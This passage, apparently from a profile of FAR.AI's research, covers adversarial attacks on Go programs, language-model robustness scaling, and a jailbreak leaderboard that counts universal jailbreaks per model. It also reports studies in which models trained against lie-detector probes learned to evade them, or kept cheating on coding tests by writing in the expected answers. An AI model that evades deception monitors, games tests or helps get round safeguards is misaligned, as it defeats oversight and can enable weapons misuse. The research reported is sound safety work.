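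Wu offered an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties again. Rings in danger are so rare in ordinary games that training would do little to correct the error. In Wu's test positions, breaking the ring made the misjudgement disappear, even when the rest of the fight stayed much the same. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly the reason.

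### Beating the programs by hand

Pelrine studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine would build a small living group where KataGo would surround it, loosely enclose the surrounding stones, and then fill their liberties while KataGo played elsewhere. Pelrine also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Engadget reported in *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. The opponent, run by someone outside the team, was a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

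These wins are good evidence that the attacker had found a general weakness instead of memorising a few lucky sequences. Without further training, the automated attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was predicting KataGo's replies, not theirs. Other people later used the ring strategy by hand against several Go programs, including the closed-source FineArt, which shows that a method developed on a public system can work on a private one.

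### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues took up essentially Wu's question in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They tested each defence by training new attackers against it, as Gleave usually does.

Wu had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself started from positions with dangerous rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original attacker. But after the attacker was trained further against a defended network, using 8% as much computing as the defence had, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

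A different attacker, which did not use rings, got KataGo to give up two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then stopped KataGo from capturing back, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this gift attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training. The team then beat the May 2024 network with a larger ring.

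For the second defence, the team ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. In each defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself to maintain its general strength. With a modest amount of search, the final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the next attacker in the series beat it using a ring with a smaller group inside. So did a separately trained attacker that had never played the intermediate versions.

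The third defence tested Wu's explanation. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly instead of passing information between neighbours. It took 563 GPU-days to train and won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played a program of this kind, won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits. Convolutional networks therefore cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore these positions. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

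| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
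| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Board* that the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, and that the December 2023 network's losses to the new ring attack fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Still, the successful attackers took much less computing to train than their victims. The separately trained attacker used under 5% as much as its victim, and the last attacker in the series used 26%.

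*Adversarial policies in Go* calls defending against any one fixed attack "quick and easy". But KataGo learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea, although humans find them all about equally easy to handle. One possible solution is to train against a very large collection of attacks. This would require a way to find them with less computing, because the attackers took 18 times as much computing as the defenders in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a varied population of opponents, as Czempin had tried in laser tag, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

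### What the result means outside Go

Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the programs are far better than people on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training consists entirely of trying to beat an opponent. Three sensible defences still failed, which is a good reason to doubt that other systems will become robust just by becoming more capable. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* raised the same concern about more general AI systems.

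But the experiments do not show that every AI system has a reliable exploit that takes few resources to find. The programs tested were trained in similar ways, and the team accepted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. As in the robot study, the victims were also frozen, so they could not learn from an attack. Gleave accepted in the Reddit discussion that many real systems could. A company can also watch for suspicious users and block them, which a Go program cannot do. The newest KataGo network in the defence study dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later versions.

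### Who did the work

Wang invented the attacker's search, Dennis supplied the position that started the project, and Pelrine worked out what the attacker was doing in terms a Go player could use. Viktor Pogrebniak built the system for moving the attacker on to harder opponents, and Joseph Miller built the website that displays the games. The method derives from the 2020 study, but Gleave's colleagues contributed much of what made it work on Go.

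Pelrine, Wang and Gleave were equal co-advisers on the defence study. Euan McLean, then employed by FAR.AI, wrote the first draft from the technical team's notes. Nir Shavit supervised Wang's PhD at MIT, according to FAR.AI's page *Tony Wang*. The page also lists an affiliation with NIST, the US standards agency, but not his role there. Wang later worked on defending language models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide help it should refuse.

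Tom Tseng's role grew the most. Tseng ran the tests on other Go programs and many of the evaluations for the first paper, then wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments for the second. FAR.AI's page on Tseng lists a master's degree from MIT and earlier jobs as a software engineer at Gather and Cruise. Tseng stayed at FAR.AI and moved on to language models. Gleave is more likely to have directly influenced Tseng than Wang, who had a supervisor elsewhere, or Pelrine, who arrived as a critic.

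## Testing language models at FAR.AI

The Go team had shown that a very capable program could still be easy to beat, but it had tested only a few programs. Language models come in families of many sizes, so researchers can check whether the bigger ones are harder to attack. FAR.AI had proposed this kind of measurement in its 2023 research agenda, and its staff spent much of the next two years on it.

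### Does robustness grow with scale?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared models across three orders of magnitude in size. Nikolaus Howe, a graduate student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, started the project in June 2023. Ian McKenzie joined in January 2024, wrote the code for the main attack and rebuilt the software to handle large training runs. Oskar Hollinsworth joined that May and designed the experiments on how attacks improve with more computing power.

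They used two families of open models. The ten Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts during training. The Qwen2.5 models were newer and stronger, and ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Six of the seven tasks were questions with two possible answers, such as whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive or whether two passwords matched. The seventh tested whether Qwen2.5's chat models would refuse harmful questions.

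Spam filtering is very different from the misuse that worries FAR.AI, but tasks with two possible answers have practical advantages. It is obvious when an attack has worked, and even the smallest model does most of these tasks well. The team counted only examples that a model got right before the attack, so that ordinary errors would not count as a lack of robustness. The attack success rate was the share of those examples that the model got wrong after the attack.

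Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a 6.7-billion-parameter model did worse than one about fifty times smaller. Size made no clear difference when models compared the lengths of two words.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of those and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computing overall, because each round took more. They were also more robust to a slightly altered attack, although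 no model was very robust to a version that differed more from the training examples.

The attacker can spend more too. To see who gains when both do, the team fixed the attack success rate at 2% and plotted the computing needed to reach it against the computing spent on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, and a straight line on such a plot means that

$$A = kD^s$$

where $A$ is the attacker's cost, $D$ is the defender's, $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ sets its height. Doubling $D$ multiplies the attacker's cost by $2^s$. If $s$ were 0.5, a made-up value for illustration, doubling the defence would make the attack only about 1.41 times as expensive, and a hundredfold increase in defence would make it 10 times as expensive. The two sides keep pace only when $s$ is 1.

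Every slope was below 1, so at any given model size the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. But the lines for larger models sat higher on the plot, and this could matter more in the long run. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 for two models, and $k$ is 1 for the small one and 20 for the large one. If the defender uses 100 units of compute, the attacker needs 10 units against the small model and 200 against the large one. Against the large model, the attacker needs more compute than the defender until the defender has used 400 units. If $k$ kept rising with model size, that threshold would keep rising too.

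Howe and colleagues presented this as an extrapolation. They tested one kind of defence, while companies combine several, and they drew most of their evidence from classifiers instead of chatbots. Attack and defence also use compute differently, since the defender trains the model once and the attacks in this study had to start a new search for each example.

The study carries out Gleave's 2023 proposal fairly directly, and Gleave advised throughout and often led the group's meetings. Still, the team credited a conversation with the researcher Daniel Ziegler with helping focus an earlier version on scaling. McKenzie had also been thinking about scale, and was first author of a 2023 paper on 11 tasks at which language models got worse as they grew.

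McKenzie had previously built evaluations for OpenAI's policy research team and taken a master's degree in AI at Edinburgh. His other main project at FAR.AI was STACK, which showed that safeguards built from several layers can still fail against an attack designed for them. According to FAR.AI's page *Ian McKenzie*, he left in August 2025 and is now at Google DeepMind. Hollinsworth was an algorithmic trader in Dublin before moving into AI research. FAR.AI's page *Oskar Hollinsworth* still lists him on its technical staff, where his work now includes reducing deception in language models.

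### From adviser to head of technology

Kellin Pelrine took a less direct route into FAR.AI. His undated web page, *Kellin Pelrine*, describes him as a PhD candidate at McGill University and Mila, chief technology officer of a start-up called Stitch, and a research adviser to FAR.AI. He already had master's degrees in economics and applied mathematics, and led teams with more than forty collaborators on subjects such as misinformation and human trafficking. He describes realistic data and thorough experiments as central to his approach, so he did not need to learn their importance from Gleave.

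Pelrine has since finished his PhD and now leads the technical work of FAR.AI's Frontier Safety division, according to the institute's page *Kellin Pelrine*. The division began with red-teaming and is expanding into safeguards and broader evaluations. Schmidt Sciences' page, also titled *Kellin Pelrine*, lists him in a research programme on trustworthy AI. His subjects include persuasion and the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

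Some of this work extends the Go team's approach to commercial systems. In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues found weaknesses in three new features OpenAI had released for developers building on GPT-4. TamperBench (2026) compares how well the safeguards of 21 open-weight models hold up when someone modifies the models.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), which compared how hard it was to get the main models of four American companies to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Gleave and Pelrine were among the fifteen people who prepared it.

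The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose openly. Outside specialists reviewed the other half, which were technical questions whose answers would have little legitimate use. The team then built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 on the advice of an experienced red-teamer.

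Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tested each attack on eight requests per area. They tested those that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, and those that passed the second round on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set for an area counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that an attacker could reuse for almost any question on the subject.

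Scoring responses was difficult because some models now answer dangerous questions politely and at length without giving any dangerous information. Automated graders therefore checked whether each response complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. When FAR.AI staff labelled 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

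| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one area. In cyber alone, finding a universal attack at random cost about $24, according to FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The cost figures for Claude and GPT are statistical lower bounds, because nobody found a universal jailbreak whose cost they could estimate. All the costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting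 what a criminal would spend.

Grok and Gemini held up much better on biology than on the other areas. Between Grok 4.3 and 4.5, the number of expert-guided biological jailbreaks fell from ten to none, while the counts in the other areas stayed about the same or rose. This suggests that the company could strengthen its safeguards and had concentrated on one area. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave gave a partly innocent explanation, saying that companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it and because dangerous questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones there. Much of the knowledge needed to make chemical weapons, by contrast, also has ordinary industrial uses.

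The models refused openly malicious requests almost every time without a jailbreak, but with one, it was barely harder to get answers to those requests than to the technical ones. Gleave thought developers might have good reason to ignore stated intent, since an attacker can rephrase a question, but that they might also have neglected an easy improvement.

The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks, although Gleave's teams had used them against every defence they tested in Go, because running them against so many requests would have been too expensive. It can therefore show that a model is weak but not that it is secure. Gleave estimated that a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. For this reason, FAR.AI calls its pass mark a "minimal standard", and it argues that any company could reach it with defences that competitors already use.

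It is also unclear how dangerous the answers were, because the graders checked that they were specific and relevant but not that they were correct. In one study that Gleave discussed, jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while later research at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. Rohin Shah, who directs safety work at Google DeepMind, objected that jailbreaks vary in severity and that the results were not a full assessment of Gemini. His objection is fair, but it would not explain a gap of 249 to 0 between models that faced the same attacks.

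### Newer models and other testers

The first edition covered only models that companies run on their own servers, where they can add monitors and filters. FAR.AI left out open-weight models while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave said the team had never needed more than a few hours to break one.

That autumn, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, which they tested for *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. It complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they attacked it. A low rate of compliance with direct requests is a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack.

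Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer commercial models. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's dollar costs, but OpenAI's model again did better than Google's.

The US Government Accountability Office reached a less reassuring result the same month. Its investigators got past safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for building an explosive and attacking an electrical grid (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). Getting a single plan is easier than finding an attack that works on 75% of requests, so the result is consistent with the leaderboard, but it shows that a model could pass FAR.AI's test and still reveal plans like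 these.

### Does publishing the results help?

A public ranking of safeguards might help attackers choose which model to try first. To reduce this risk, Timm and colleagues removed operational details from the public version and showed the full one to the companies before release. Governments, AI safety institutes and established security researchers can ask for access.

Gleave and colleagues also argue that an attacker will probably try other models if one refuses, and that most of the techniques were already public. These arguments answer the worry about techniques well but are less convincing about the ranking, which could still save an attacker some time.

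FAR.AI's experience with reporting problems privately is the better argument for publication. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer responded to a serious universal jailbreak with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority. If some companies can easily ignore private reports, public comparison at least gives customers and governments a reason to press them. Gleave wants to go further and have outside bodies impose standards, because he does not trust the companies to regulate themselves.

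FAR.AI says its findings have strengthened the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies' reactions to the leaderboard do not show whether this is true. Anthropic attributed its result to its own sustained investment, and Google DeepMind said it was constantly improving its safeguards.

In February 2026, Pelrine's team at FAR.AI followed up on its earlier persuasion work by retesting whether models would comply with requests to persuade people of extreme views, such as support for terrorism. The newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any jailbreak. So if FAR.AI's earlier findings did lead Google to make a fix, it did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved their models for reasons unrelated to FAR.AI's work.

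### Looking inside a network that plans

FAR.AI recommends probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, as one defence. Gleave's colleagues Mohammad Taufeeque and Chris Cundy have worked on what probes can reveal and whether developers can rely on them.

Taufeeque studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and worked on the *imitation* library early in his time with Gleave. His best-known study at FAR.AI, *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, appeared in 2024. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. DeepMind researchers had found in 2019 that a certain kind of network solved more levels when given extra computation steps before moving. This looked like planning, although nobody had programmed it to plan.

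Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of this kind with 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It sometimes walked in circles before a difficult stretch, which apparently gave it more time to compute. They trained probes to predict its future moves from its activations. A probe might pick up a pattern that the network never uses, so they also changed the activations along the directions the probes had found. The network's later moves changed accordingly, which is much better evidence of an internal plan than the probes' predictions alone.

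They also altered the network so that it could play on boards larger than the 10-by-10 grids it had trained on, and it solved some very different and difficult levels. This matters for AI safety because a system that plans may competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Researchers can study this in a small network before they try to study it in a language model.

This study is further from Gleave's usual approach than anything else in Taufeeque's work, because the network was small and the aim was to explain it instead of making it fail. The last author was Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher then at FAR.AI. The last author is usually the supervisor, so Garriga-Alonso may have influenced the study more than Gleave did.

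### Training models with lie detectors

Cundy came to FAR.AI after a PhD at Stanford under Stefano Ermon. Like Taufeeque, he was still on the staff in July 2026. Much of his work with Gleave concerns lies, meaning statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle is lying if it has learned the right date, but only mistaken if it hasn't. A lie detector has to distinguish these cases, because otherwise it is only checking facts, and doing so unreliably.

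A probe that recognises lies would be useful for monitoring a finished model. Developers could also use one during training, by giving the model less reward whenever the probe catches it lying. But the model might learn to evade the probe and go on lying, which would leave developers worse off than before, because they would trust a probe that no longer worked.

Cundy and Gleave tested this in their 2025 paper *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response, and added a lie detector to the step that decides which responses a model should learn to prefer. With a training method in which the model keeps generating new responses and learning from them, some models ended up deceptive more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough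 lies, or when the training kept the model close enough to its starting point. Training on a fixed set of responses kept deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracy.

Taufeeque, Stefan Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy moved to a more natural setting in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They trained language models on programming tasks where a model could cheat by writing in the answers the tests expected, and penalised the model whenever a probe detected deception. Some models became honest, but others went on cheating undetected. Models were most likely to become honest when the penalty was strong and the training also limited how far they could drift from their original behaviour.

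These studies follow Gleave's practice of trying to break a defence before recommending it. Their results are more hopeful than those of the Go experiments, but the models and tasks were still fairly controlled, and a more capable model might find ways to deceive that these models did not. Hollinsworth has since led a study of how training with lie detectors changes with scale, and FAR.AI has assembled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts for research on falsehoods told knowingly.
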